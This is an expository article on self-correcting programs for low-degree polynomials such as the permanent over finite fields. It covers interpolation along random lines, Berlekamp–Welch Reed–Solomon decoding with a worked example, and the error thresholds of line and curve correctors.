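# Error thresholds of polynomial self-correction, and list decoding beyond them

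## Correcting a program that is wrong on some inputs

Self-correction is a technique in theoretical computer science for getting correct answers out of a program that is sometimes wrong. The program computes a function f correctly on most inputs, but its user cannot tell on which inputs it is wrong. A self-corrector is a randomised procedure that treats the program as a black box. To find f(x) for a given x, it runs the program on several other inputs, picked at random, and calculates f(x) from the results. This works only for functions with enough internal structure, and the main examples are polynomials of low degree. For those, the procedure returns the right value with high probability on every input, including inputs on which the program always fails. The error rate at which it stops working depends on the degree of the polynomial, the method, and whether the user needs a single answer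 or can accept a short list of candidates.

The idea comes from work on program testing in the late 1980s. Proving a large program correct is laborious, while testing it on samples misses rare errors. Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan, and also Richard Lipton, proposed a different approach, as Trevisan recounts in *Some Applications of Coding Theory in Computational Complexity* (2004). A self-tester rejects any program that is wrong on many inputs, and a self-corrector then corrects the few errors that a passing program may still have. *Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems* (Rubinfeld, Luby and Blum, 1994), first presented in 1990, developed the pair into a general framework.

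The method for linear functions is the easiest to follow. Take f(x) = c·x, with arithmetic modulo a prime and a constant c that the user does not know. To learn f(x), the user draws a random number r, runs the program on x + r and on r, and subtracts the second result from the first, since f(x + r) − f(r) = f(x). For any x, the inputs x + r and r are each uniformly random on their own. If the program is wrong on 10% of all inputs, each run therefore has a 10% chance of being wrong, so both are right at least 80% of the time, even if the program is always wrong on x itself.

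### Finite fields, low-degree polynomials and the permanent

A field is a number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide by anything except zero, under the usual rules. A finite field has finitely many elements, and its size q is always a prime or a power of a prime. When q is prime, the elements are the whole numbers from 0 to q − 1, and one replaces each sum, difference or product with its remainder after division by q. In the field of size 101, for instance, 60 + 70 = 29, and 2 × 51 = 1, so dividing by 2 is the same as multiplying by 51. Finite fields suit self-correction because one can draw an element uniformly at random, and it stays uniform after one adds a fixed element to it or multiplies it by a fixed non-zero one.

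A polynomial in several variables is a sum of terms, each a coefficient times a product of variables. The degree of a term is the number of variables in the product, counting repeats, and the total degree d of the polynomial is the largest degree among its terms. For example, x₁²x₂ + 5x₃ has total degree 3. "Low degree" means d is smaller than q, usually much smaller.

The standard example is the permanent of a square matrix. Choose one entry from each row so that no two of them share a column, multiply the chosen entries, and add up the products over all possible choices. In symbols, for an n by n matrix M,

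per(M) = Σ_σ M₁,σ(1) · M₂,σ(2) · … · Mₙ,σ(n),

where σ runs over all n! permutations of the columns. A 2 by 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d) has permanent ad + bc. The determinant has the same products but puts a minus sign in front of half of them, and the signs make it easy to compute by elimination. No comparable shortcut is known for the permanent. If the rows stand for workers, the columns for jobs, and an entry is 1 where the worker can do the job and 0 otherwise, the permanent counts the ways of giving every worker a different job. Leslie Valiant proved that this 0–1 case is already complete for #P, the class of problems that ask how many solutions a quickly checkable puzzle has; Beame and Dalvi (2004), in *#P, the Permanent, and Toda's Theorem*, go through the proof. An efficient method for it would therefore solve every counting problem of that kind.

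The permanent of a 10 by 10 matrix is a sum of 10! = 3,628,800 products of ten entries each, so it is a polynomial of degree 10 in 100 variables. A computer can add up that many products directly, so nobody needs a self-corrector at this size, but the small numbers make the example easy to follow. For a 30 by 30 matrix, the sum already has more than 10³² products. The example uses two fields, of size 101 and 10,007. The degree is about a tenth of the field size in the smaller one and about a thousandth in the larger. Very small fields can behave quite differently. *Lecture 16* (Sudan, Redlich and Saraf, 2007) points out that −1 equals 1 over the field with two elements, so the permanent equals the determinant and is easy to compute.

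The error rate δ of a program is the fraction of all inputs on which its output is wrong, and its agreement with the true function is 1 − δ. For a program that computes the permanent of 10 by 10 matrices over the field of size 101, there are about 10²⁰⁰ inputs, and all of them count equally toward δ, including matrices whose permanents no one needs.

### How far apart two polynomials lie

Correction is possible because two different low-degree polynomials cannot agree on many inputs. By the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, a polynomial of total degree d that is not identically zero is zero on at most a fraction d/q of all inputs.

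With one variable, this is the fact that a non-zero polynomial of degree d has at most d roots. For more variables, the proof is by induction. Let k be the highest power of x₁ that occurs. The terms containing x₁ᵏ add up to x₁ᵏ · g, where g is a non-zero polynomial of degree at most d − k in the remaining variables. Suppose the remaining variables are drawn at random before x₁. By the induction hypothesis, g is zero with probability at most (d − k)/q. If g is not zero, the result is a polynomial of degree k in x₁ alone, and a random x₁ is one of its roots with probability at most k/q. The two bounds add up to d/q.

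If P and Q are different polynomials of degree at most d, then P − Q is a non-zero polynomial of degree at most d, so it is zero on at most a fraction d/q of the inputs. P and Q agree only on those inputs, so they disagree on at least a fraction 1 − d/q. No better bound holds for the whole class, because (x₁ − 1)(x₁ − 2)…(x₁ − d) is zero on exactly a fraction d/q of the inputs. Any other polynomial of degree at most 10 differs from the permanent of a 10 by 10 matrix on at least 90% of all matrices over the field of size 101, and on at least 99.9% over the field of size 10,007.

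Self-correction can also be described in terms of coding theory, the study of how to store or send data so that a damaged copy remains readable. The values of a polynomial on all inputs form one long string. Strings from different polynomials differ in most places, so it may be possible to recognise the original after some damage. Polynomials in one variable give the Reed–Solomon codes, and those in many variables give the Reed–Muller codes. A faulty program for a polynomial is then a damaged Reed–Muller string, and a self-corrector is what Arora and Barak, in *Computational Complexity*, call a local decoder, a procedure that recovers any one position of the string by looking at only a few others. According to Trevisan, this view became common only in the late 1990s, about a decade after the first self-correctors.

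### A random line through the input

The first corrector for polynomials looks at the polynomial the program should compute along a single line through the input space, where only one variable is left. This avoids having to work out all the coefficients of the full polynomial. A polynomial of degree 10 in 100 variables can have about 47 trillion coefficients, and the number grows rapidly with the size of the matrix. The corrector finds f(a) as follows.

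1. Draw a direction b uniformly at random from the whole input space.
2. Run the program on the d + 1 points a + b, a + 2b, …, a + (d + 1)b.
3. Find the one polynomial h of degree at most d, in a single variable t, that takes the d + 1 returned values at t = 1, 2, …, d + 1.
4. Return h(0).

Substituting a + tb into f replaces each variable with an expression of degree 1 in t, so f(a + tb) is a polynomial in t of degree at most d. Any d + 1 of its values determine it, and its value at t = 0 is f(a). The procedure never runs the program on a, so it needs d + 1 different non-zero values of t. The field must therefore have at least d + 2 elements, which is 12 in the running example.

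A 2 by 2 permanent over the field of size 101 illustrates the arithmetic. Let a be the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), whose permanent is 1·4 + 2·3 = 10, and suppose the randomly drawn matrix b has rows (5, 1) and (0, 2). The permanents of a + b, a + 2b and a + 3b are 45, 100 and 74. For degree 2, the interpolation formula is h(0) = 3h(1) − 3h(2) + h(3), which gives 135 − 300 + 74 = −91, and −91 equals 10 in this field. If the program had returned 99 instead of 100 for a + 2b, the result would have been 13. A single wrong value always makes the result wrong, because every value has a non-zero weight in the formula. The 10 by 10 permanent requires eleven values, with weights 11, −55, 165, −330, 462, −462, 330, −165, 55, −11 and 1.

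The line trick was first used for privacy. The 1990 abstract of *Encrypted Queries to Multiple Oracles* describes someone who wants the value of a function at x from powerful parties, called oracles, without letting any of them learn x. With a single oracle this is impossible for the hardest functions of interest, under a standard assumption of complexity theory. With several oracles that cannot talk to each other, one can send each oracle one point of a random line. A single point is uniformly random, so it carries no information about x. Feigenbaum and Fortnow, in *On the Random-Self-Reducibility of Complete Sets*, credit the construction to Donald Beaver and Joan Feigenbaum, who described it in terms of arithmetic circuits. According to the same paper, Lipton later used it to test programs, was the first to state it for polynomials, and observed that it applies to the permanent.

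### How many errors interpolation can absorb

For any fixed non-zero t, the point a + tb is uniformly distributed because b is, so each of the d + 1 runs goes wrong with probability δ. The points are not independent, since any two of them determine the rest. By the union bound, which does not require independence, the probability that at least one of the d + 1 values is wrong is at most the sum of their individual error probabilities, (d + 1)δ. If all the values are correct, the procedure returns f(a).

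The usual requirement on a self-corrector is that it be right on every input with probability at least 2/3, where the probability refers to the corrector's own random draws. Interpolation meets it whenever (d + 1)δ ≤ 1/3, that is, whenever

δ ≤ 1/(3(d + 1)).

For the 10 by 10 permanent, the error tolerance is 1/33, or about 3%. It does not depend on the field size, so it is the same for a field of 101 elements as for one of 10,007.

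The 2/3 is a convention, as Arora and Barak note, and any constant above one half would do, because one can repeat the whole procedure with fresh random directions and take the most frequent result. After k repetitions, the probability that the right value lacks a majority is at most e^(−k/18), by a standard tail bound. In the running example, 250 repetitions, or 2,750 runs of the program, bring this probability below one in a million. Feigenbaum and Fortnow prove a similar result for procedures that start from a success probability of 3/4.

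The method's weakness is that it tolerates fewer errors as the degree rises. The tolerated error rate is 1/6 for a linear function, 1/9 for a quadratic one, and only a third of one percent for a polynomial of degree 100. A sharper bound would not remove this dependence. If errors fall on the inputs independently at random, all eleven values needed for degree 10 are right with probability (1 − δ)¹¹, which is 72% at an error rate of 3%, about one half at 6%, and 9% at 20%. For degree 100, the probability is below 5% even at an error rate of 3%. The right result may still be the most frequent if the wrong results differ from one another, but nothing guarantees that they do. Interpolation uses only as many values as it needs, so one wrong value is enough to make the result wrong. Methods that read more points of the line and allow for some wrong values among them can tolerate far higher error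 rates.

A user also needs some reason to believe that δ is below the threshold. For the permanent, the program itself can help provide one through a check due to Noam Nisan, which Sudan and Christiano (2009) describe in *Lecture 16*. The check works upwards from small matrices. Expansion along the first row turns the permanent of a matrix of size k + 1 into a combination of k + 1 permanents of size k. Once the user has established that the program is right on nearly all matrices of size k, the corrector can compute those smaller permanents reliably. The user then draws random matrices of size k + 1, computes their permanents by expansion, and compares the results with the program's direct outputs. If they match on many draws, the error rate at size k + 1 is probably low too.

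### Errors in the worst possible places

The derivation does not depend on which inputs the program gets wrong. An adversary who knows the corrector, and even the input a in advance, may choose both the wrong inputs and the wrong values. The bound for the 10 by 10 permanent still holds as long as the wrong inputs make up no more than 1/33 of all matrices, because the adversary cannot predict the direction b. For example, the program could be wrong on every matrix of zeros and ones, for which the permanent counts assignments of workers to jobs. Over the field of size 101, these make up roughly 10⁻¹⁷⁰ of all matrices, so the corrector would recover the permanent of each one.

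Complexity theorists use the contrapositive of this result. If no efficient randomised method computes the permanent of every n by n matrix for all n, then no efficient program can keep its error rate at or below 1/(3(n + 1)) for every n, because the corrector would turn such a program into such a method. In this sense, the permanent is as hard to compute on random matrices as on the worst ones, provided the field is large enough.

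The guarantee requires the program to be a fixed function, whose value on an input does not depend on earlier queries. Sudan and Christiano contrast such a program with a prover, a party in an interactive proof that may adapt its replies to the conversation so far. An adaptive respondent can defeat the line corrector. The first point, a + b, reveals nothing about a. After the second, the respondent can compute 2(a + b) − (a + 2b) = a, and now knows both the input and the line. It can then move h(0) to any value it chooses by giving one false value at the third point and correct values everywhere else. It can do this in every repetition, so a majority vote does not help. Yet the same respondent might answer every isolated query correctly, in which case a test on single random inputs would find an error rate of zero. Randomness in the program is harmless if the chance of a wrong value depends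 only on the current input, because each run still goes wrong with probability δ on average and the union bound applies as before.

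## Berlekamp–Welch decoding: recovering a polynomial from partly wrong values

With more than the d + 1 values that the line corrector reads, one can recover a polynomial even if some of them are wrong and nobody knows which. Suppose someone has n pairs (x, y) of elements of a finite field, with all the x's different. An unknown polynomial p in one variable, of degree at most d, satisfies y = p(x) for all but at most e of the pairs. The task is to find p. Coding theorists know this as the decoding problem for Reed–Solomon codes, and the Berlekamp–Welch algorithm solves it whenever

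n ≥ d + 1 + 2e.

To recover a polynomial of degree d, Berlekamp–Welch needs the d + 1 points required for interpolation, plus at least two more for each wrong value. A polynomial of degree 10 with values at 100 points has 89 extra points, so the algorithm tolerates 44 wrong values. For a fixed degree, the share of wrong values it tolerates approaches one half as the number of points grows. With n points and a degree of n/100, almost half of the values can be wrong, as Lin notes in *Low Degree Polynomial Recovery*.

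The factor of two can be interpreted as one extra point to replace the lost value and another to compensate for not knowing where the error is. In *The Decoding of Reed-Solomon Codes*, McEliece (1988) counts an unreadable value as one and a wrong value as two, and the total may not exceed the surplus. If a program crashes on 20 of the 100 points, the user can drop those points and still recover the polynomial when up to 34 of the other 80 values are wrong.

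### Equations that also hold at the wrong points

The algorithm relies on a polynomial E that is zero exactly at the wrong points. If the errors are at x₁, x₂ and so on, then E(x) = (x − x₁)(x − x₂)…, with one factor per error. This is the error-locating polynomial. At the outset, nobody knows E any more than p. Still, every pair satisfies

y · E(x) = p(x) · E(x).

Where y is right, the two sides are equal because y = p(x). Where y is wrong, both sides are zero.

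These equations are hard to solve directly for the coefficients of E and p, because the right-hand side multiplies unknowns by unknowns. The solution is to define N = E · p and treat the coefficients of N as separate unknowns. Since x and y are known, the equation N(x) = y · E(x) is linear in the coefficients of N and E. The algorithm then runs as follows.

1. Set e to half the surplus n − d − 1, rounded down.
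2. Write E as a polynomial of degree at most e and N as a polynomial of degree at most d + e, both with unknown coefficients.
3. Set up the equation N(x) = y · E(x) for each of the n pairs, and find any solution in which the coefficients are not all zero.
4. Divide N by E. If the division leaves no remainder and the quotient has degree at most d, return the quotient. Otherwise, report that no polynomial of degree at most d fits all but e of the pairs.

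E has e + 1 coefficients and N has d + e + 1, for a total of d + 2e + 2 unknowns. For 100 points and degree 10, there are 45 + 55 = 100 unknowns and 100 equations. If at most e values are wrong, the true E and E · p form a non-zero solution. If n = d + 2e + 1, there is one more unknown than there are equations. Because the equations have no constant terms, a non-zero solution then exists even for meaningless data, and only step 4 can detect the problem.

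### Why every solution gives the same quotient

A short proof in Trevisan's appendix shows that any nonzero solution to the system gives the correct polynomial as N/E. The proof is needed because treating N as a free polynomial discards the information that N is a multiple of E, so a solution might otherwise be unrelated to the true E.

Let (E, N) and (E′, N′) be two non-zero solutions. Neither E nor E′ can be the zero polynomial. If E were zero, N would be zero at all n points, and since its degree is at most d + e, which is less than n, N would be zero as well. Now compare the products N · E′ and N′ · E. At each of the n points,

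N(x) · E′(x) = y · E(x) · E′(x) = N′(x) · E(x).

The products N · E′ and N′ · E both have degree at most d + 2e, so their difference does too. The difference is zero at n points, where n is at least d + 2e + 1. A non-zero polynomial cannot have more roots than its degree, so N · E′ = N′ · E everywhere, and the quotients N/E and N′/E′ are equal. When at most e values are wrong, one solution consists of the true E and the product E · p, whose quotient is p, so every solution gives p.

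The algorithm needs the full surplus of 2e points only for this proof. The proof also explains why the user does not have to know the exact number of errors. If there are fewer than e errors, the system has many solutions, in which E contains extra factors. N contains the same factors, so they cancel when N is divided by E.

### A worked example with seven elements

Let p(x) = 2x + 3 over the field of size 7. Its values at x = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 are 3, 5, 0, 2, 4, 6. Suppose the data are 3, 0, 0, 2, 1, 6 instead, with errors at x = 1 and x = 4. Here n = 6 and d = 1, so the surplus is 4, which is just enough to correct e = 2 errors.

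Multiplying E and N by the same constant gives another solution, so one can set the leading coefficient of E to 1. Write E = x² + a₁x + a₀ and N = b₃x³ + b₂x² + b₁x + b₀. The six equations, reduced modulo 7, are:

- x = 0: b₀ = 3a₀
- x = 1: b₃ + b₂ + b₁ + b₀ = 0
- x = 2: b₃ + 4b₂ + 2b₁ + b₀ = 0
- x = 3: 6b₃ + 2b₂ + 3b₁ + b₀ = 2a₀ + 6a₁ + 4
- x = 4: b₃ + 2b₂ + 4b₁ + b₀ = a₀ + 4a₁ + 2
- x = 5: 6b₃ + 4b₂ + 5b₁ + b₀ = 6a₀ + 2a₁ + 3

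The first three give b₀ = 3a₀, b₁ = 4b₂ and b₃ = 2b₂ + 4a₀. With these, the equation for x = 5 becomes b₂ = 2a₁ + 3, and the one for x = 4 becomes a₀ = a₁ + 2. The equation for x = 3 then leaves a₁ = 2. It follows that a₀ = 4, b₃ = 2, b₂ = b₁ = 0 and b₀ = 5, so

E = x² + 2x + 4 and N = 2x³ + 5.

The table compares the two sides of N(x) = y · E(x) at every point.

| x | p(x) | y | E(x) | y · E(x) | N(x) |
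|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

To divide N by E, we subtract 2x · E = 2x³ + 4x² + x from N, which leaves 3x² + 6x + 5 = 3 · E. The quotient is therefore 2x + 3, the original polynomial. The roots of E are 1 and 4, the two points with wrong values.

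If only the value at x = 1 had been wrong, E could have been (x − 1)(x − c) for any c in the field. All seven of these solutions give 2x + 3.

### The data as a fraction

One can also read the method as interpolation with a fraction N/E in place of a polynomial. Kopparty's *Interpolation Decoding* states the convention this requires, which is that at each point either E(x) is non-zero and N(x)/E(x) = y, or E(x) and N(x) are both zero. In the example, the fraction (2x³ + 5)/(x² + 2x + 4) takes the recorded values at x = 0, 2, 3 and 5. At x = 1 and x = 4 it becomes 0/0, which places no condition on y. A fraction of low degree can fit all the data because it can become 0/0 at the errors, and cancelling the common factor leaves p.

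*The Berlekamp-Welch Algorithm*, a set of lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, gives a geometric version. The equation y · E(x) − N(x) = 0 describes a curve through all the data points. For the solution of lowest degree, the curve consists of the graph of p and one vertical line through each error. In the example, these are the line y = 2x + 3 and the vertical lines x = 1 and x = 4. The equation contains y only to the first power, and allowing higher powers leads to list decoding.

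### One error too many

Suppose the value at x = 0 is also wrong. Then three of the six values are wrong, and the guarantee no longer applies. The outcome depends on the wrong value at x = 0.

If it is 1, the data are 1, 0, 0, 2, 1, 6. The only solution, up to a constant factor, is E = x² + 2x + 5 and N = 6x² + 3x + 5. Dividing N by E leaves remainder 5x + 3, so the algorithm reports a failure. E has no roots in the field, so it marks no positions as errors.

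If the value is 0, the only solution is E = 1 and N = 5x³ + 6x² + 3x, again up to a constant factor. The division leaves no remainder, but the quotient is a cubic through all six points, and the polynomial must have degree at most 1. A decoder that checked only the remainder would return this cubic. Omitted checks were common in practice. McEliece found that almost all published Reed–Solomon decoders could output a result when no valid one was within range, and that a small change to each would prevent this. For Berlekamp–Welch, the two checks in step 4 are enough. If the quotient h has degree at most d, then E(x) · (h(x) − y) = 0 at every point, so h can differ from the data only at the roots of E, and E has at most e roots.

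If the value is 2, no check helps. The data are now 2, 0, 0, 2, 1, 6, and the line 5x + 2 fits them at x = 0, 1, 4 and 5. The algorithm returns 5x + 2 and places the errors at x = 2 and x = 3, where the data are correct. This answer meets the algorithm's criterion, because 5x + 2 disagrees with two of the values and the true polynomial disagrees with three.

McEliece and Swanson (1985), in *On the Decoder Error Probability for Reed-Solomon Codes*, call the first kind of outcome decoder failure and the second decoder error. They wanted to know how often data from a space probe would be wrong without anyone noticing. The Voyager code used blocks of 255 symbols and could correct up to 16 errors in each. If a block has more errors than that, and all patterns with the same number of errors are equally likely, the probability of a decoder error is below 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. More generally, it is below 1/e!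 for a decoder that corrects e errors, if the field has more elements than there are points. For 100 points and degree 10 over the field of size 101, this bound is less than 10⁻⁵⁴. The risk is much higher in the small example, where three random errors lead to a false line in one case out of twelve.

These probabilities do not apply when an adversary chooses the errors. With 45 wrong values out of 100, the algorithm always reports failure, since any other polynomial of degree 10 fits at most the 45 wrong values and ten of the right ones, one short of the 56 matches the algorithm requires. With 46 wrong values, an adversary can take a second polynomial that agrees with p at ten points and copy its values at 46 others. The algorithm then returns the second polynomial.

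The limit can be raised when an adversary chooses only some of the wrong values and the rest are uniformly random. *Unique Decoding of Reed–Solomon and Related Codes for Semi-Adversarial Errors* (Brakensiek, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for this case that needs s polynomials evaluated at the same points, with each error damaging all s values at once. With high probability, it can correct a number of errors up to s/(s + 1) of the surplus. For two polynomials of degree 10 and 100 points, this is 59 errors, of which the adversary may choose up to 30. For a single polynomial, the limit is half the surplus, as in Berlekamp–Welch. If the adversary chooses all the errors, Berlekamp–Welch is already optimal, and extra polynomials do not raise the limit.

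### Running time

An alternative is to guess which values are wrong and check whether a polynomial of the allowed degree fits the rest. For 44 errors among 100 points, there are about 5 × 10²⁸ sets to try, and the number grows exponentially with the number of errors. Picking eleven points at random and testing the polynomial through them is much faster at this size, since about one choice in 950 contains only correct values. But the average number of attempts grows exponentially with the degree, and at degree 100 with the same share of errors, it exceeds 10²⁵.

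Berlekamp–Welch replaces the search with one system of linear equations and one division. Solving the system by Gaussian elimination takes on the order of n³ field operations, or about a million for 100 points. According to Kopparty, with faster algebraic algorithms the time grows only slightly faster than n, and the method is almost as fast as interpolation without errors.

### Origin

Reed and Solomon published their codes in 1960. That same year, Peterson found an efficient decoder for a related family, the BCH codes, and in 1961 Gorenstein and Zierler showed that it could also decode Reed–Solomon codes. Stanford's lecture notes *Algorithms for Reed-Solomon Codes* date methods that take about n² steps to the late 1960s. Lloyd Welch and Elwyn Berlekamp later found a more direct way to solve the same problem.

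Welch and Berlekamp described the method in a 1986 patent, *Error correction for algebraic block codes*, assigned to Cyclotomics, a company in Berkeley. Conventional decoders began by computing syndromes, which are weighted sums of powers of the error positions. The patent's method skips the syndromes and looks for a fraction N/W, where the roots of W give the error positions. The version with linear equations is a simplified form for teaching, while the patent builds up N and W step by step, which suits hardware. The patent also describes a device for magnetic tape with 34 parallel tracks, 28 for data and six for redundancy. *Highly resilient correctors for polynomials*, a later paper on self-correction, cites the patent. In that setting, the values to be decoded are a program's outputs along a line or curve through its input space.

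## From random lines to random curves

Combining the random line with Berlekamp–Welch decoding gives a corrector that tolerates some wrong values among those it reads. Over the field of size 101, a line has 100 points besides the input itself, enough to recover a polynomial of degree 10 despite 44 wrong values. The corrector can fail only if the random line contains more than 44, and the bound on how often this happens limits the method to error rates below a quarter. Replacing the line with a random curve raises the limit to almost one half when the field is large.

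### Decoding along a line

Let x be the input whose value the user wants. The line corrector works as follows.

1. Draw a direction b uniformly at random from the whole input space.
2. Run the program on x + tb for all q − 1 non-zero values of t.
3. Use Berlekamp–Welch decoding to look for a polynomial h of degree at most d that fits all but at most (q − d − 2)/2 of these values.
4. Return h(0), or report a failure if there is no such h.

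As with interpolation, each of these points is uniformly random, so the program is wrong there with probability δ. With 100 points, the expected number of wrong values is therefore 100δ, even though the points depend on one another, because the expectation of a sum is always the sum of the expectations.

Markov's inequality uses this average to bound the failure probability. A nonnegative quantity with mean m is at least k with probability at most m/k. Decoding can fail only if at least 45 of the 100 values are wrong, so the failure probability is at most 100δ/45. This is below one half when δ is below 22.5%, and then a majority vote over enough random lines gives the right value with any desired certainty.

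The same calculation works for any number n of points on the line. Decoding can fail only if at least (n − d)/2 values are wrong, so the failure probability is at most 2δ/(1 − d/n), and the vote succeeds if

δ < (1 − d/n)/4.

With n = q − 1, this is (1 − d/q)/4, apart from a tiny correction for the missing point. The threshold is 22.5% for degree 10 over the field of size 101 and just under 25% over the field of size 10,007. If the user wants each attempt to be right with probability 2/3, the 4 becomes a 6. Arora and Barak state the result in this form, which gives 15% for the smaller field.

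Trevisan describes a version that reads only 3d points on the line, where d is the degree. For degree 10, that is 30 points, and the decoder can correct up to 9 wrong values among them. If δ is below 1/12, the expected number of wrong values is below 2.5, so by Markov's inequality decoding succeeds with probability at least 3/4. With a vote, the same 30 points suffice for error rates up to 1/6. Degree 100 requires 300 points, but these two error rates don't change with the degree.

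### Why lines stop at a quarter

Although Markov's inequality is often loose, a sharper analysis would not give a better threshold, because an adversary can make the line corrector fail at an error rate only slightly above the guarantee.

The adversary picks one input x to attack. Any two lines through x meet only at x, so every other input lies on exactly one of them. The adversary selects slightly more than half of these lines and leaves the rest alone. Along a selected line, let p be the true polynomial, and choose ten non-zero values t₁, …, t₁₀ and a non-zero constant c. Then

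h(t) = p(t) + c(1 − t/t₁)(1 − t/t₂)…(1 − t/t₁₀)

is another polynomial of degree at most 10. It equals p at the ten chosen points, and at t = 0 it equals f(x) + c. As in the 46-error attack on Berlekamp–Welch decoding, the adversary copies the values of h at 46 of the other 90 points, and the corrector returns f(x) + c. The constant c is the same on all selected lines, so this false value receives more than half of the votes.

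The attack changes 46% of the points on just over half of the lines, or about 23% of all inputs. For any degree and field, changing slightly more than half of the points on slightly more than half of the lines is enough, or about a quarter of all inputs. Repeating the procedure does not help, because each new line through x is bad with probability above one half.

The gap between 22.5% and 23% comes from lines with exactly 45 wrong values, on which the decoder always reports a failure rather than a false value. If the corrector leaves failed lines out of the vote and takes the most frequent result, the adversary needs at least as many lines with 46 or more wrong values as lines with 44 or fewer. That requires corrupting at least 23% of all inputs, so the attack is optimal against this version of the corrector.

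The damage may be limited to a single input. Suppose the adversary chooses the lines and the points on them at random. A line that does not pass through x meets each line through x at most once, so its errors come from many different lines. About 23 of its 100 points will be wrong, and rarely as many as 45. The corrector therefore still works for almost every input other than x. But a self-corrector has to be right on every input, so failing at x alone breaks the guarantee.

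The attack succeeds because errors can cluster on lines through x. These lines have only 23 wrong values on average, but almost half of them have none and the others have 46. A better corrector has to read points whose errors cannot cluster this way.

### A curve with two random coefficients

Peter Gemmell and Madhu Sudan solved this problem in 1992 by replacing the line with a curve. The corrector draws two elements a and b of the input space, independently and uniformly at random, and runs the program on N points of

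c(t) = x + ta + t²b,

one for each of N different non-zero values of t. The curve passes through x at t = 0, so the corrector again decodes a polynomial in t and returns its value at zero.

With two random coefficients, any two points of the curve (other than x) are independent of each other. To see this, take two different non-zero values t and u, and any two inputs y and z. The curve is at y for the value t and at z for the value u exactly when

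a + tb = (y − x)/t and a + ub = (z − x)/u.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives (t − u)b = (y − x)/t − (z − x)/u. Since t − u is not zero, exactly one b satisfies this, and the first equation then determines a. So each pair (y, z) comes from exactly one choice of (a, b). All choices of (a, b) are equally likely, so all pairs (y, z) are too, which means that c(t) and c(u) are uniform and independent.

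The points of a line are not pairwise independent, since x + b determines x + 2b, and they all lie in a single direction from x. The direction from x to the curve's point at t is a + tb, which changes with t, so unless a and b are proportional, each point of the curve lies on a different line through x. An adversary who corrupts half of the lines through x will corrupt some points of nearly every curve, but rarely most of them.

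The price is a higher degree. Substituting c(t) into f replaces each variable with an expression of degree 2 in t, so f(c(t)) can have degree 2d. The 2 by 2 permanent shows the effect. Let x be the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), whose permanent is 10, let a have rows (5, 1) and (0, 2), and let b have rows (1, 0) and (2, 1). The permanent along the line x + ta is

10 + 25t + 10t²,

while along the curve it is

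(1 + 5t + t²)(4 + 2t + t²) + (2 + t)(3 + 2t²) = 10 + 25t + 19t² + 9t³ + t⁴.

Both polynomials have the answer, 10, as their constant term, but the second has two more coefficients to determine. For the 10 by 10 permanent, the degree rises from 10 to 20. With 100 points, the decoder can then correct 39 errors instead of 44, since (100 − 20 − 1)/2 rounds down to 39.

### The error rate a curve can absorb

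Pairwise independence allows the use of Chebyshev's inequality, by which a random quantity differs from its mean by k or more with probability at most its variance divided by k².

Let W be the number of wrong values among the N points. Its mean is Nδ. Each point contributes a variance of δ(1 − δ), which is at most 1/4. The contributions are pairwise independent, so their covariances are zero and the variance of W is the sum of these variances. It is therefore at most N/4, no matter how the adversary distributes the errors.

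Decoding can fail only if W is at least N/2 − d. Suppose the error rate satisfies

δ ≤ 1/2 − d/N − s

for some positive slack s. Then the mean of W is at least Ns below the point of failure, and by Chebyshev's inequality

failure probability ≤ (N/4)/(Ns)² = 1/(4Ns²).

The term d/N is the loss due to the doubled degree. The slack s allows for random variation in W, and it can be smaller when the corrector reads more points.

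In the field of size 101, with N = 100 and degree 10, the threshold before slack is 40%. With a slack of 10 percentage points, the corrector tolerates an error rate of 30% and fails with probability at most 1/4. The usual success probability of 2/3 requires a slack of about 8.7 points, which raises the tolerated rate to 31.3%. A majority vote needs only a failure probability below 1/2, which raises the rate to 32.9%. A one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality, which ignores the harmless case of unusually few errors, raises it further to about 35%.

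With 10,000 points from the field of size 10,007, d/N is 0.1%, so the threshold before slack is 49.9%. One percentage point of slack is now enough for a failure probability of 1/4. The table compares the three correctors for degree 10. All figures come from the basic inequalities above and are rounded down.

| Corrector | Field of size 101, one attempt right with probability 2/3 | Field of size 101, with majority vote | Field of size 10,007, one attempt right with probability 2/3 | Field of size 10,007, with majority vote |
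|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpolation on a line | 3.0% | 4.5% | 3.0% | 4.5% |
| Decoding on a line | 15.0% | 22.5% | 16.6% | 24.9% |
| Decoding on a curve | 31.3% | 32.9% | 49.0% | 49.1% |

The attack that defeats the line corrector does not work here. With 23% of all inputs wrong, W has mean 23 and variance about 17.7 on a curve of 100 points. The corrector fails only if W reaches 40, which is 17 above the mean, and the probability of this is at most 17.7/17², or about 6%.

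No corrector that returns a single answer can tolerate an error rate above half the distance between two polynomials, which is about 45% for the smaller field and 49.95% for the larger one. The curve corrector comes within one percentage point of this limit over the larger field but falls about 12 points short over the smaller one. The doubled degree accounts for five of those points and slack for the other seven.

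### Queries and field size

Each attempt of the curve corrector over the field of size 101 requires 100 runs of the program, compared with 11 for interpolation. The total number of runs also depends on how many attempts the vote needs, and it needs far fewer curves than lines. At an error rate of 20%, the bound on the line corrector's failure probability is 20/45, only slightly below one half. To guarantee an error probability below one in a million, the vote then needs about 2,200 lines, or 220,000 runs. On a curve, the mean number of wrong values is 20 and the variance is 16, so the failure probability is at most 16/20², or 4%. Fifteen curves give the same guarantee, for a total of 1,500 runs.

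Once d/N is small, most of the remaining gap between the threshold and one half comes from the slack, which shrinks as 1/√N. Halving the gap therefore takes about four times as many points. For degree 10 and a success probability of 2/3, 10,000 points give a threshold of 49.0%, and reaching 49.9% takes about 770,000.

A curve has only q − 1 points besides x, so the field size limits how many points the corrector can read. Over the field of size 101, it can read at most 100 points per curve, and drawing more curves does not remove the loss from the doubled degree. The user cannot always choose the field, but the application may require a large one anyway. The permanent of a 10 by 10 matrix of zeros and ones can be as large as 3,628,800. Computing the exact permanent in a single computation requires a prime field larger than that, which has more than enough points for a threshold of 49.9%.

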